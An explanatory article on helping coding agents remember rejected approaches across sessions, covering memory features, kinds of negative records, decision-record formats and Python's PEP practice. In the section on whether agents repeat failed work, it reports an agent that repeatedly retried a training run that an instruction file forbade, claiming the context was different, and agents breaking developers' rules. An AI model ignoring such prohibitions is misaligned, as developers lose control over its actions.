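# How AI agents can remember rejected approaches across sessions

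## Why agents retry what was already ruled out

AI agents that work on the same project over many separate runs sometimes propose an approach that an earlier run tried without success or that somebody rejected for a good reason. This can happen even with a capable model, because a new run usually starts without the conversations from earlier runs, and a rejection that nobody wrote down exists only in those conversations. Most research on the problem concerns coding agents, but other agents that start afresh each time face it too.

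### Agents, sessions and context windows

An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. A coding agent has tools to list, open, search and edit files and to run tests. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) explains how such agents work using Ark, a small agent for teaching and research whose central loop takes 18 lines of code. A program sends the model standing instructions, the task and a history of the steps so far. The model replies with a request for one tool. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the history and sends everything again, until the model outputs that the task is finished.

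Language models keep nothing from one request to the next, so the program running the agent has to store the session's history and resend all of it each time. This text serves as the agent's memory of the session. It must fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, lists windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. When the window fills up, many agents replace the earlier part of the history with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes. This is called compaction, and the agent continues working without whatever the shorter version omits.

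A session is one continuous run of an agent, which ends when its working context closes. Within a session, the history of the run helps prevent repetition. Ark instructs the model not to repeat a search unless it still lacks information, and the model can comply because the history contains the earlier result. Ark discards the history when the run ends, so the next run starts with an empty one. Valente suggests saving the history to disk as a natural extension, so that a later run could resume an interrupted task or reuse information from an earlier run.

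Four things can outlast a session. The first is the code, along with its version history in a tool such as git. The second is a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, a text file that people often write by hand and that an agent loads at the start of every session. The third is a memory store, which holds records outside the model that later sessions can read. In many products, the agent writes these records itself. The fourth is saved transcripts, which help a later session only if they still exist and something reads them. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after 30 days by default (Dolezal, *Episodic memory for coding agents*, 2026), but a one-line lesson drawn from a transcript stays in the memory store.

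### The token-renewal case

A web application gives each user who signs in a login token, a string of characters that the server accepts as proof of identity for a limited time. Some operations run so long that the token expires before they finish, and users are signed out without warning. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) uses a slightly different version of this example to illustrate a proposed way of writing commit messages, the notes that accompany each saved change in git.

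There are at least three ways to fix the fault. One is to make tokens valid for 24 hours, so that they outlast any operation, but the company's security policy rules this out. The usual worry is that a thief can use a stolen token until it expires.

Another option is a background timer that fetches a new token before the old one expires. In Stetsenko's example, the only reason given for rejecting it is "race condition", a fault in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous events finishes first. Suppose the server cancels the old token as soon as it issues a new one, and the timer asks for a new token just as a long operation sends a request with the old one. If the renewal arrives first, the operation's request fails because its token is no longer valid. Otherwise the request succeeds, so a developer may run the program fifty times without seeing the fault.

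The remaining option, which goes into the code, is to renew the token inline. The application fetches a new token only after a request fails, then carries on.

Some weeks later, a developer opens a new session and asks the agent to remove the short pause that users notice when a token expires. The agent reads the code, finds the inline renewal, and correctly sees that each expiry causes one failed request. It proposes a background timer to renew the token in advance. The idea is reasonable, and nothing in the files gives a reason to reject it. The agent may build the timer and run the tests, and the tests may well pass, since the fault depends on unlucky timing.

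In Stetsenko's example, the same code also deliberately treats every error in a broad class as a possible token expiry, because the login server returns inconsistent error codes when a token expires. To a newcomer, this looks like careless error handling that needs tidying up.

### What the code leaves out

Working code contains the approach somebody chose. Code that handles renewal inline, without a timer, looks the same whether nobody thought of a timer, somebody built one and deleted it, or a colleague vetoed it. An agent reading the file can't tell which happened, and would normally assume that nobody has added a timer yet.

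Version history often leaves out rejected approaches. A commit stores the difference between the code before and after a change. If the developer tried the timer for an afternoon and removed it before committing, that difference contains no timer. If one commit added the timer and a later one removed it, the history would hold a trace, but the agent would have to look for it, and the removal alone would not explain why the timer was rejected. Commit messages usually add little. A typical one for this case would state that the change handles expired tokens, which a reader can see from the change itself. Stetsenko calls the missing reasoning the "Decision Shadow" of a commit and proposes adding lines to the message for, among other things, the rejected options. The argument rests on how version control works rather than on measurements, though measurements are hardly needed to show that a commit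 lacks information nobody recorded in it.

A better model or a larger context window solves only part of the problem. A strong model might infer from the way the program runs that a timer risks a race condition, but it could not infer a company security policy that appears nowhere in the project. Rejections that depend on outside facts, such as a policy, a contract, or a complaint from one customer, are the hardest to reconstruct.

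In *Everything the model forgets between sessions*, the developer Roland Leth (2026) describes building a food journal with Claude Code. Leth banned one word from the app's interface because it promised more certainty than the app could deliver, replaced it everywhere, and checked the whole product to make sure none was left. But Leth forgot to write down the ban, and a few weeks later the word reappeared in text written in a new session. The new text was sensible. A product from which a word has been removed looks like one where nobody has needed the word yet, so removing every instance did nothing to protect the decision.

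Leth adds that such errors get through because a model with no record of a decision produces what looks like ordinary work, and only someone who remembers the decision will catch it. A model that argues against the decision is easier to handle, since the developer can see the disagreement and refuse. Leth's other example is work put off on purpose, such as a shortcut that has to be removed before launch. After a couple of weeks, the code looks the same whether somebody postponed the task for a reason or everybody forgot it.

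Leth's account is a single anecdote, but there are counts for a related problem, agents rediscovering facts. *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory* (Dolezal, 2026) examined 107 coding sessions on Vercel's AI SDK, a software library, and found 68 facts that recurred across separate tickets (assigned pieces of work). Agents learned one build requirement in 59 sessions across 40 tickets. In one of those sessions, the tests could not import a package because its compiled output was missing, although the package itself was present. Dolezal writes for Dosu, a company that sells memory tools for agents, and has an interest in the problem looking large, but more than half the sessions is still a striking rate for a single fact.

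These figures cover facts that agents relearned, not rejected approaches that they retried. When an agent forgets a build step, the tests fail, and the agent loses some time in each session working out why. The background timer causes no such failure on most days, and a 24-hour token never does, because it works but breaks a policy. So agents can rediscover most of what they forget about a project, but rediscovery is least reliable for rejections.

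### Which agents keep anything between sessions

Agents differ in whether they remember anything from earlier sessions. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents as of early 2026. Five keep no memory between sessions: SWE-agent, AutoCodeRover, mini-swe-agent, DARS-Agent and OpenHands. This is unsurprising for the first four, which exist mainly to solve independent benchmark problems. But many people also use OpenHands interactively. It loads instructions that a user has written but never adds to them. Some of the five save transcripts, but later runs don't read them.

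Five agents that people run from the command line or inside an editor have some form of persistence, and Rombaut found that it varies a great deal:

- Aider loads a configuration file that the user writes, and keeps a cache of its analysis of the code.
- Cline and Gemini CLI give the model a tool for writing its own standing notes, which later sessions load.
- Codex CLI, from OpenAI, extracts memories from recent sessions in the background, without the model having to decide during the work what to keep.
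- OpenCode stores whole sessions in a database so that a user can resume one.

The count of five is generous. Rombaut does not count OpenHands's instruction files as memory, because the agent never writes them, and by that test Aider would drop out too. OpenCode's database lets an old session continue, which is different from informing a new one. Agentless and Prometheus fit neither group. Agentless keeps intermediate results so that it can restart a run, and Prometheus has an elaborate memory service even though it was built for benchmarks. Rombaut's comparison of memory omits the thirteenth agent, Moatless Tools.

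The study also excludes Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot, whose source code is not public. The vendors' documentation is the best source on these tools, and it shows that memory between sessions became a standard feature during 2026.

In Claude Code, every session still begins with a fresh context window. Knowledge carries over in two ways, through context files and through auto memory, in which the agent writes notes for itself. As of late November 2026, according to Anthropic, auto memory is on by default for sessions on the user's own machine. It saves, among other things, corrections from the user and decisions that the agent cannot derive from the code or the git history. The rejection of the 24-hour token fits that description well. The timer is a less certain case, because auto memory skips whatever the agent can derive from the code, and Anthropic gives "debugging fixes" as an example.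 Skipping a fix is sensible when the next session can read it in the code. The failed attempts that came before it are not in the code, but an agent could easily treat them as debugging fixes too and not save them. As recently as June 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* listed debugging insights and architecture notes among the things that auto memory kept. The notes also stay on one machine, so a colleague's agent starts without them.

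Codex has a comparable feature, which OpenAI's *Memories* described in late May 2026 as off by default and, at launch, unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Once a user turns it on, Codex waits until a session has been idle for a while and then summarises it in local files. OpenAI's list of what Codex can remember includes "known pitfalls", which would clearly cover the timer. OpenAI also advises teams to put rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md or in documents stored with the code, rather than rely on these memories.

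GitHub (2026) opened Copilot's memory to all paying customers as a public preview on 15 January. On 4 March, GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced that the feature was on by default for individual subscribers. By mid-November it was on by default in VS Code too, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*. Copilot's memory works differently from the other two. GitHub explains that Copilot stores each fact about a project with citations to the code that supports it, and checks those citations against the current version of the code before using the fact. It uses only the facts that pass, and deletes any that go unused for 28 days.

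This check is a good defence against outdated facts, but it works less well for rejected approaches. Suppose the timer had been submitted as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review, and the reviewers had closed it because of the race condition. Copilot can pick up facts from a closed pull request, but GitHub's check stops them from affecting its behaviour unless the current code supports them. That keeps Copilot from acting as though the application had a timer. It may also filter out the one lesson worth keeping from the closed request, that a timer caused a race, because no current code shows it. A fact about the chosen design, such as "tokens renew inline because a timer caused a race", could cite the renewal code, but the citation would verify only that tokens renew inline and not the reason.

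## Kinds of negative knowledge and the case for keeping it

A note that reads "no background timer" could mean a bug, a design choice, an order from the security team or a plan for later. A later agent needs to know which, because that determines what it can conclude from the note and which events would cancel it. A stored statement like this is a negative record, and there are four main kinds.

### Four kinds of negative record

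The record of a failed attempt is an observation of what happened when somebody tried an approach that did not work. In the token-renewal case, a developer might build the timer, start a long export and see some of its requests fail.

A rejected alternative is an option that somebody considered and turned down for a reason, whether or not anyone tried it. The team could turn down the timer without writing any code, because they would rather have users notice a short pause than have an operation occasionally fail. This judgement depends on the team's goals, so another team could accept the same facts and choose the timer.

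A prohibition is an instruction not to do something, from someone with the authority to give it. The ban on 24-hour tokens is one.

A postponed option is one that someone has put off until a certain date or until a condition is met. For example, the team may intend to narrow the renewal code's broad error handling once the login server returns consistent error codes.

| Kind | What a later agent may infer | What would reverse it |
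|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | This version failed under these conditions. Whether other versions would fail is a guess. | A success under the same conditions, or a relevant change in the conditions |
| Rejected alternative | The people deciding preferred something else, given their goals and what they knew. The option may well work. | A change in the goals, or in the facts behind the reason |
| Prohibition | The agent must not do this within the stated scope. Nothing follows about whether it would work. | Withdrawal or an exception by someone with authority |
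| Postponed option | The option is still open, but not yet. | The arrival of the date or condition |

One approach can have several records. For example, if a timer fails in a trial and the lead developer then forbids timers, a later successful trial overturns the record of the failure, but the ban still applies.

Existing tools make only some of these distinctions. *PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) describes a memory tool for coding agents that stores attempts, each marked as worked, failed or partial, separately from decisions. It has no separate type for a prohibition or a postponed option, so both would have to be stored as decisions or general notes. The tool also fills its log automatically and treats a reverted commit as a failed approach. But a team may revert a working change because a release date moved, and the log would then record the change as a failure even though nobody saw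 it fail.

A closed pull request also doesn't always mean that the approach failed. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, examined 326 fixes that agents had worked on and that projects closed without merging. The failed attempts include 59 fixes that failed tests and 50 that were incorrect or incomplete. Maintainers turned down another 16 after review and revision. A further 26 concerned low-priority or obsolete issues, a category that includes both postponed work and work nobody needs any more. The largest group, 72, closed because another pull request had resolved the issue, which is not evidence against the approach.

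*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) found clear agent failures in only 35.7% of 353 rejected pull requests. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no apparent reason. An agent that treats every closed pull request as a failed approach would lack evidence for that conclusion in about two-thirds of these cases.

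### Hard cases

Sometimes a fix fails because the test is unreliable and occasionally fails on correct code. The test did fail, but that does not show that the fix was wrong. If a test fails at random in one run out of five, a correct fix has a 20% chance of failing a single run and a less than 1% chance of failing three in a row. Until someone reruns the test, the record should give the test's name and the number of runs, and leave open whether the approach works.

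A true observation can also lead to a false conclusion. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) studied 1,794 runs of coding agents on command-line tasks, of which 1,184 failed. In one run, the agent got the message "sudo: not found", meaning the machine lacked sudo, a program for running commands with administrator rights. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the directory it needed, and built everything in the wrong place. A later session would have benefited from a record of the message, but a record of the agent's conclusion would have misled it.

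An attempt can fail because a sound idea was badly implemented. Zhao and colleagues traced 8.8% of the failed runs to a reasonable strategy that the agent did not carry out correctly, and another 8.8% to an outside obstacle. Recording the strategy as the cause of failure would therefore be wrong in more than one failed run in six. The timer could be such a case. A version that held back other requests during the renewal might avoid the race, so "a timer that renewed during other requests failed" is a safer record than "timers fail".

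People often record an option as failed when it was rejected only because it would take too much work. Suppose the login server could keep each old token valid for a minute after issuing a new one. That would make the timer safe, but the team rejects the change because it would take two weeks. As far as anyone knows, the option works. A later agent can conclude only that two weeks was too much at the time. The record needs to include the estimate because a faster way to make the change would reverse the decision. If the team plans to do the work next quarter, the option is postponed rather than rejected.

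A user's veto without a reason is a prohibition. The agent has to respect it, but learns nothing about whether the approach works. It is better to record the user's words, the date, and the fact that the user gave no reason, so that a later agent can ask. If the agent guesses at a reason, such as a race condition, a later agent might drop the veto once somebody has fixed the race condition.

A pull request closed without comment is weaker evidence against an approach than a veto, because whoever closed it may have objected to the approach or may just have been tidying up. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) found no clear reason for 151 of 306 rejected fixes.

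### Origins of the idea

The idea that knowing what not to do is a form of knowledge predates language models. *Negative Expertise* (Minsky, 1994) criticised the expert systems of the time, which encoded specialists' knowledge as rules, because nearly all their rules had the form "if X happens, do Y". Competence also requires rules about what not to do, such as "if you are close to a precipice, don't walk towards it".

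Minsky pointed out that negative knowledge never appears in behaviour, because an observer sees only the steps an expert takes, not the ones the expert avoids. Asking the expert doesn't help much, because the avoidance is largely unconscious. Working code has a similar gap, since it doesn't show which approaches were rejected.

*Negative Expertise* also argues that any way of reasoning is safe only within certain limits, so people need to mark those limits as well as learn what lies inside them. Minsky also thought it more efficient never to generate a bad option than to generate and reject it. For example, someone leaving a room does not consider jumping out of the window. A written record cannot quite achieve this with an agent, because the agent has to read the warning and then apply it while choosing, and it may still choose the rejected approach.

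Minsky offered arguments rather than experiments, and left open how much of human competence is negative. *Negative Knowledge*, a 2008 theoretical paper by Martin Gartmeier and colleagues, brought the idea into research on professional learning. It defined negative knowledge as what a person has learned from experience about what is wrong and what to avoid in a given work situation. People acquire much of it from their own mistakes. Unlike a professional, who brings that experience to the next job, an agent keeps only what it or someone else has stored.

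### The argument in five premises

The case for keeping a negative record is that it will save a later session from repeating a mistake. That depends on five premises:

1. Without the record, an agent would try the approach again.
2. The record is accurate.
3. The record reaches the agent before it chooses.
4. The record applies to the task and still holds.
5. The agent follows the record.

Suppose an agent is about to retry the timer, so the first premise is true, and each of the other four has an 80% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The chance that the record validly prevents the retry is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Making one of the four certain raises this to only 51%, while raising all four to 95% gives 81%. The percentages are invented, but they show why perfect storage helps little if agents seldom read or follow the records.

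The consequences also depend on which premise fails. If the record never reaches the agent, the session goes as if there were no record. A wrong or outdated record is worse than none if the agent follows it, because the agent then gives up a good option.

*Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a months-long project that illustrates two of the weak points. At the end of each session, an automatic process proposed dead ends and decisions to store. Usually the agent reviewed them, and a human checked its reviews in batches. The review kept 47 of 186 dead ends and 59 of 154 decisions. This suggests that most of what such a process captures is not worth keeping, though some of the rejected entries were noise rather than errors. Early in the same project, the agent proposed building a subsystem in three sessions in a row, although it already existed, unused, in the code. The design documentation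 had been delivered to the agent's context each time, but the agent did not use it.

### Do agents repeat failed work?

To support the first premise, Malo and Qiu write that a study of failed agent pull requests found "repeated application of the same fix without proper testing or evolution". The study they cite, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* by Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), does not contain those words or measure how often agents repeat failed fixes.

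Ehsani and colleagues sorted 600 rejected pull requests by the main reason for rejection. Reviewers never meaningfully engaged with 38% of them, 23% duplicated another pull request, and 17% failed automated builds or tests. The duplicates repeated work that another pull request already contained, rather than an approach that had failed. The closest match to repeating a rejected approach is a group of nine pull requests in which agents misunderstood or did not follow reviewers' instructions, sometimes through several rounds of feedback. That happened within single pull requests, so it is poor evidence about forgetting between sessions.

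In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models on 50 bug-fixing tasks, five times per task, starting every run with a fresh copy of the code. On 19 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and every patch failed the tests. The same happened on 33 tasks with Llama 4 Maverick, 7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On almost every task, a model succeeded either in all five runs or in none. Newer models have overtaken all four, so the counts are dated, but they show that starting over did not by itself lead these models to new ideas.

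Mehta concludes that agents repeat the same wrong fix. On one measure of textual overlap, where 1 means identical, GPT-5's failed patches for the same task scored 0.27, compared with 0.01 for patches from different tasks. This comparison is biased toward that conclusion because any two patches for one bug are likely to touch the same code. Some of the failed patches may have tried different ideas.

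Mehta also tested whether general advice would help. GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% when it was asked to explain its understanding of the bug before editing, and to 44.0% when it was asked to write a failing test first. Neither prompt included what earlier runs had tried, which is the information a negative record would add.

A case in *SWE-Trail* (2026) comes closer to that. In five attempts at one task, the agent made a one-line edit without checking it, and all five failed. A program then used this history to decide when to generate and compare several possible next actions in new runs. Four of the five new runs solved the task. But the agent never saw the history, and this is a single example that illustrates a method.

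*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) gives the clearest report of an agent repeating a recorded failure. The agent trained a model for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, at least six times across several runs. Each time the model overfitted, fitting its training data too closely to do well on new data. An instruction file stated that 100 epochs caused overfitting and forbade testing it again. The agent justified its retries by saying that the context was different this time. This is strong evidence that agents retry failed approaches, but it also casts doubt on whether they follow a record telling them not to.

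Agents also repeat themselves within sessions, where forgetting is a less likely explanation. Zhao and colleagues found that in 15% of failed runs, the agent mostly kept repeating the same approach after the run had become unrecoverable. Those runs accounted for 29% of all the steps wasted after runs became unrecoverable.

Evidence from everyday work is broader but less specific. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found that patterns of misalignment, such as breaking a developer's rules, persisted across adjacent sessions. In 91.49% of the cases with a visible resolution, the user had to correct the agent explicitly. These patterns are types of error, so a recurrence need not involve the same rejected approach.

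Dolezal, whose employer sells memory tools, offers similarly indirect evidence by counting relearned facts. The 107 sessions produced 242 facts, and 68 of them (28%) appeared on more than one ticket. Another 74 recurred only within a single ticket, which is less surprising because Claude Code and Codex both worked on the same tickets. Dolezal states that the 59 sessions that learned the build rule were not 59 identical failures. The project's AGENTS.md file already listed the build command, and Codex loaded that file every time. Agents still had to work out that a missing build explained the failed import, so part of what they relearned was why the command was needed, rather than the command itself.

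So agents repeat failed work when the same approach keeps seeming like the natural choice. None of these figures measures how likely it is that an agent will retry a particular rejected approach in an ordinary session, so a team deciding what to record has to estimate that itself.

### What a record is worth

The expected value of a negative record in one session is p·c·q − f·d − r, where:

- p is the chance that an agent would retry the approach without the record.
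- c is the cost of a retry.
- q is the chance that the record prevents the retry.
- f is the chance that the record wrongly blocks a good option.
- d is the loss when it does.
- r is the cost of reading the record.

The first premise corresponds to p and the other four together to q. In the timer case, suppose one session in 50 involves token renewal and the agent would build a timer in half of those, so p is 0.01. Suppose a developer needs six hours to find the intermittent fault and remove the timer, so c is 360 minutes. With q at 0.41, the record saves an average of 0.01 × 360 × 0.41, or about 1.48 minutes per session.

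Now suppose that in one session in 500 an agent rejects a timer because of the record when the timer would have been fine, perhaps in another service where old tokens stay valid, and that this wastes two hours. The average loss is 0.002 × 120, or 0.24 minutes per session. If reading the one-line record takes the equivalent of 0.01 minutes, the net saving is about 1.2 minutes per session, or ten hours over 500 sessions.

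A record's net value can become negative even if nobody edits the record. Suppose the login server's maintainers change it to keep old tokens valid for a minute. The timer is now a good idea, so the record no longer prevents a mistake. Without the record, agents would still choose the timer in one session in 100. If the record reaches them 80% of the time and they follow it 80% of those times, f is 0.0064, and the record wastes almost 0.8 minutes per session on average until somebody removes it.

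Figures exist for parts of the formula. In *REM* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 without memory needed about 452,000 tokens and 12 minutes per task, which gives a rough idea of how much computing a wasted attempt uses. Malo and Qiu estimate that loading their tool's summary and related records takes 800 to 1,500 tokens at the start of a session. Reading one record therefore takes few tokens, though reading several hundred would take many. The loss of people's time varies more. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of misalignment episodes wasted users' effort and reduced their trust rather than causing irreversible damage, so a typical c is moderate, with a few very large exceptions.

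The loss from wrongly blocking good options is harder to estimate, but it is not zero. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined 76 tasks that an agent solved in all three of its runs without memory. When the agent used one of five memory systems on these tasks, manual inspection traced 115 failures to the memory. Agents tended to follow a remembered solution without checking whether it fitted the current task. The study covers remembered solutions, so it does not provide a value of f for a ban on timers, but a ban followed just as uncritically could do similar damage.

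The formula also helps choose what to record. The build rule that agents learned in 59 of 107 sessions has a high p and a low c. If learning it took five minutes each time, the average time lost was about 2.8 minutes per session. That is close to the 3.6 minutes for the timer, which agents rarely retry but lose a lot of time on when they do. A true record about an approach no agent would try has a p near zero, so it only adds reading time and the risk that an agent will misapply it.

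### Are records of success enough?

Recording only what worked is simpler than also recording what failed, and the case for doing so is largely right when tasks come back in the same form. Once a fix exists, a later agent can follow it without knowing what failed before, and a positive instruction is less likely to rule out something useful. In an example from Malo and Qiu, a program crashed on empty input. One fix failed, but checking the input before parsing it solved the problem. An agent that knows to check the input seldom needs to know about the failed fix.

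A record of what worked is less useful when somebody wants to change the thing that worked, as when the developer asks the agent to remove the pause on renewal. A record that inline renewal succeeded would not include the reason a timer, the obvious improvement, is a bad idea. A record of success would do harm in the case of the 24-hour token. The token passes every technical test, so an agent relying on a log of what worked could choose the fix that the security policy forbids.

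Some problems also have no success to record yet. In Mehta's experiment, every model failed the same eight of the 50 tasks in every run. An agent trying one of those tasks again could use the task's 20 earlier runs only to learn what had failed.

Abujadallah and colleagues recommend giving agents both hints about the approach to follow and a list of unacceptable approaches in the project's instruction file. They based this recommendation on the reasons for past rejections and did not test it. Whatever experiments show about how much agents gain from memories of success and of failure, a team can include both in the same record. For example, "Renew tokens inline, because a background timer made requests fail when the server cancelled the old token" includes the approach that worked, the one that failed, and when it failed.

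## What a decision record should contain

A one-line record such as "Renew tokens inline, because a background timer made requests fail" gives a later agent a reason, but omits who decided, the evidence that requests failed, and what would justify trying a timer again. Software teams had the same problem with human newcomers long before they used agents, and the formats they developed are a good guide to what to record.

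### Architecture decision records

An architecture decision record, or ADR, is a short text file about one design decision. Michael Nygard proposed the format in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). Nygard coined the name but not the idea of a decision log, as *Architecture Decision Record*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, points out. Each record has five parts:

- The title is a short noun phrase.
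- The context describes the facts and pressures behind the decision in neutral language.
- The decision states what the team will do, in full sentences.
- The status is proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded.
- The consequences include the drawbacks as well as the benefits.

The team numbers its records and keeps them in the project's repository. If it reverses a decision, it keeps the old record, marks it as superseded and adds a reference to the replacement. The superseded record can then serve as a negative record. Suppose the application once renewed tokens on a timer and the team then switched to inline renewal. The old record would still show why the timer had looked like a good idea, and the new one could describe what went wrong.

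Nygard worried that newcomers who come across an unexplained decision might accept it blindly, even if circumstances have changed, or reverse it blindly and damage something they didn't know about. An agent that reads an unexplained ban has the same two choices. The post's evidence that ADRs help comes from about three months of use, during which six to ten developers rotated through projects that had them. All of them appreciated the context, but nobody compared them with developers who had no records.

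Nygard's format has no "rejected" status and no section for options that the team turned down, though a writer can mention them under context. A later template, *Markdown Any Decision Records* (MADR), has a list of considered options, followed by the chosen option and the reason for choosing it. Optional sections give arguments for and against each option and state when the team should revisit the decision. A whole record can also have the status "rejected", so a team can file a proposal that it turned down.

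In MADR's short example, a project that needs readable tests considers three Java testing tools: plain JUnit5, Hamcrest and AssertJ. The project picks JUnit5 because it is a standard framework and the extra features of the other two don't justify adding a dependency. If the project later adopts AssertJ for another purpose, an agent reading the record can work out that this objection no longer applies. But the record doesn't name the extra features, so an agent with a test that needs one of them can't tell whether the team considered that feature.

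*The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled* (2022), by template co-author Olaf Zimmermann (ZIO), advises listing only options that could solve the problem and warns that "pseudo-alternatives" do not help. In a record of rejected approaches, they only add reading time.

### Older methods and why few people used them

Researchers had been working on more elaborate records of design reasoning since 1970, when Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel introduced the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS). Despite its name, IBIS is a notation that breaks a design discussion into issues, positions on each issue, and arguments for or against each position. Another method, Questions, Options and Criteria (QOC), was introduced in 1989 and requires designers to state their criteria for judging the options.

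In the token-renewal case, the criteria might be that no operation fails, users notice no pause, and the design complies with the security policy. The timer fails the first criterion, inline renewal fails the second, and the 24-hour token fails the third. An agent with this analysis could see that both obvious ways to remove the pause, the timer and the 24-hour token, sacrifice something the team cared about more.

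Neither method became routine in software development. The usual explanation is that designers have to stop designing to fill in the structure, while the benefit goes to whoever maintains the system years later. Stricter notations are easier for programs to process, but they take more effort and interrupt the work more. ADRs reduce the effort by asking for only a page or two of prose. Even so, they remain rare in open-source projects, according to earlier research summarised in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026).

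### How the Python project records refusals

The developers of the programming language Python have kept public records of rejected ideas for more than 20 years. Anyone who wants a major change to the language writes a Python enhancement proposal, or PEP. *PEP 1* (Warsaw, Hylton and colleagues, 2000) sets out the rules for these documents and calls for a section named "Rejected Ideas". This section lists ideas that people discussed but left out of the proposal, with the reasons. One stated purpose is to stop people from raising the same ideas again.

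Proposals that fail as a whole also stay on file, with a link to the decision. "Rejected" means the people in charge turned the proposal down, "Withdrawn" means its author gave it up, and "Deferred" means only that nobody is making progress on it. The record of a postponed option should name a date or condition for returning to the idea, which "Deferred" does not require.

The proposal for Python's `zip()` function contains a useful record of a rejected option. `zip()` steps through two or more lists together and stops at the end of the shortest. An early version of the proposal included an option to pad the shorter lists. The final text records that Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, rejected padding to keep the function simple. It adds that the option would be easy to introduce later if a real need arose, but impossible to remove. A reader can learn from this what the option was, who rejected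 it, why, and what would reopen the question.

A later refusal was recorded in much less detail. *PEP 3099* (Brandl, 2006) collects van Rossum's refusals for the next major version of Python. When Brandl circulated a draft in the mailing-list thread *pre-PEP*, a participant asked that each entry either link to the discussion or give a short explanation. Many entries got only the link, including one stating that `zip()` won't gain any mechanism to prevent it from stopping at the end of the shortest list.

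Fourteen years later, *PEP 618* (Bucher, 2020) proposed an option that makes `zip()` raise an error when the lists differ in length. Bucher had surveyed Python's standard library and argued that much, if not most, use of `zip()` involves lists that must be equally long. Van Rossum was again the designated decision-maker, and the option went into Python 3.10. Brandl's entry was accurate in 2006, but nothing in it indicated that evidence about everyday use might change the decision, and a reader who took it as permanent would have missed a good idea.

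In another mailing-list thread, *Things that won't change (proposed PEP)*, a participant objected to listing refusals without reasons. The participant argued that if somebody had declared that Python would never have type declarations, people might never have spent time on type hints, a related feature that Python now has. The participant wanted each entry to summarise the reasons, so that anyone reviving an idea would have to show how the new version differed from the rejected one.

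### Eight fields for a negative record

Taken together, these formats and their gaps suggest eight fields:

| Field | What to write | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Option | The exact version that somebody tried or considered | Avoiding every approach that resembles it |
| Problem | The fault or goal that the option addressed | Carrying the rejection over to a different task |
| Reason | Why the option lost | Reversing the decision blindly, or inventing a reason for it |
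| Evidence | A test, log, message or measurement, with the number of runs | Treating a guess or one unlucky run as proof |
| Conditions | The facts on which the reason depends | Applying the record where those facts differ |
| What would reopen it | An event or finding that would justify another look | Treating the rejection as permanent, or arguing about it in every session |
| Who decided | A person or role, or the agent itself | Overruling somebody with authority, or obeying an agent's guess as if it were an order |
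| Date and code version | The day and the commit | Checking the evidence against the wrong version of the code |

A decision record should contain both the reason for rejecting an approach and the evidence for that reason. The two are easy to confuse. For example, "race condition" is a reason for rejecting a timer, while a log of failed requests is evidence for it. An agent that has only the reason must either trust it or repeat the experiment.

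Conditions and reopening events also overlap. The timer fails as long as the login server cancels old tokens at once, so a change to the server would reopen the question. The question would also reopen if complaints about the pause led the team to tolerate an occasional failure, but a list of technical conditions would not include that.

In some records, a field will have no answer, such as the reason for an unexplained veto. Writing "none given" or "not tried" is better than leaving the field blank, because a blank could also mean the writer forgot.

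Teams may leave out the date and code version because they seem trivial when the record is new. Git stores both with every commit, which is one reason to keep decisions there.

### Lore: decisions in commit messages

Stetsenko's proposal, Lore, uses git trailers, which are "Key: value" lines at the end of a commit message that Git can read as structured data. The first line of a Lore message states why the author made the change, a short paragraph gives the background, and the trailers contain the details of the decision.

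"Constraint" records a rule that shaped the decision and may still apply. "Rejected" records an option and the reason for turning it down. "Directive" is an instruction to whoever changes the code next. "Tested" lists what the author checked, and "Not-tested" lists what nobody has checked. In Stetsenko's example, the author tested the renewal of a single expired token but not what happens when the login server is slow to start. If renewal later fails during a slow start, an agent can see that this case was never tested. Other trailers give the author's confidence, how much a mistake would likely affect, how hard the change would be to undo, and related commits. All trailers are optional, and teams can add their own.

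Before changing a file, the agent runs `lore context` with the file's path to get the decisions that affected it. The command `lore stale` lists constraints that may be out of date. When the agent finishes, it writes its own commit message in the same format. Git alone can also do a basic version of the search. For example, `git log --format='%h %(trailers:key=Rejected)' -- src/auth` prints the "Rejected" lines from commits that changed anything in the folder `src/auth`. For this, the agent only needs to be able to run commands, without a special memory system or a separate event log like PROJECTMEM's.

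Stetsenko makes two arguments against keeping such records in separate files. The first is that ADRs are too coarse. Teams write them for big choices, such as which database to use, but not for the far more numerous small ones, such as how one function handles errors. The second is that somebody has to update a separate file as the code changes. Stetsenko argues that a commit message cannot drift out of sync because it is permanently attached to the change it describes.

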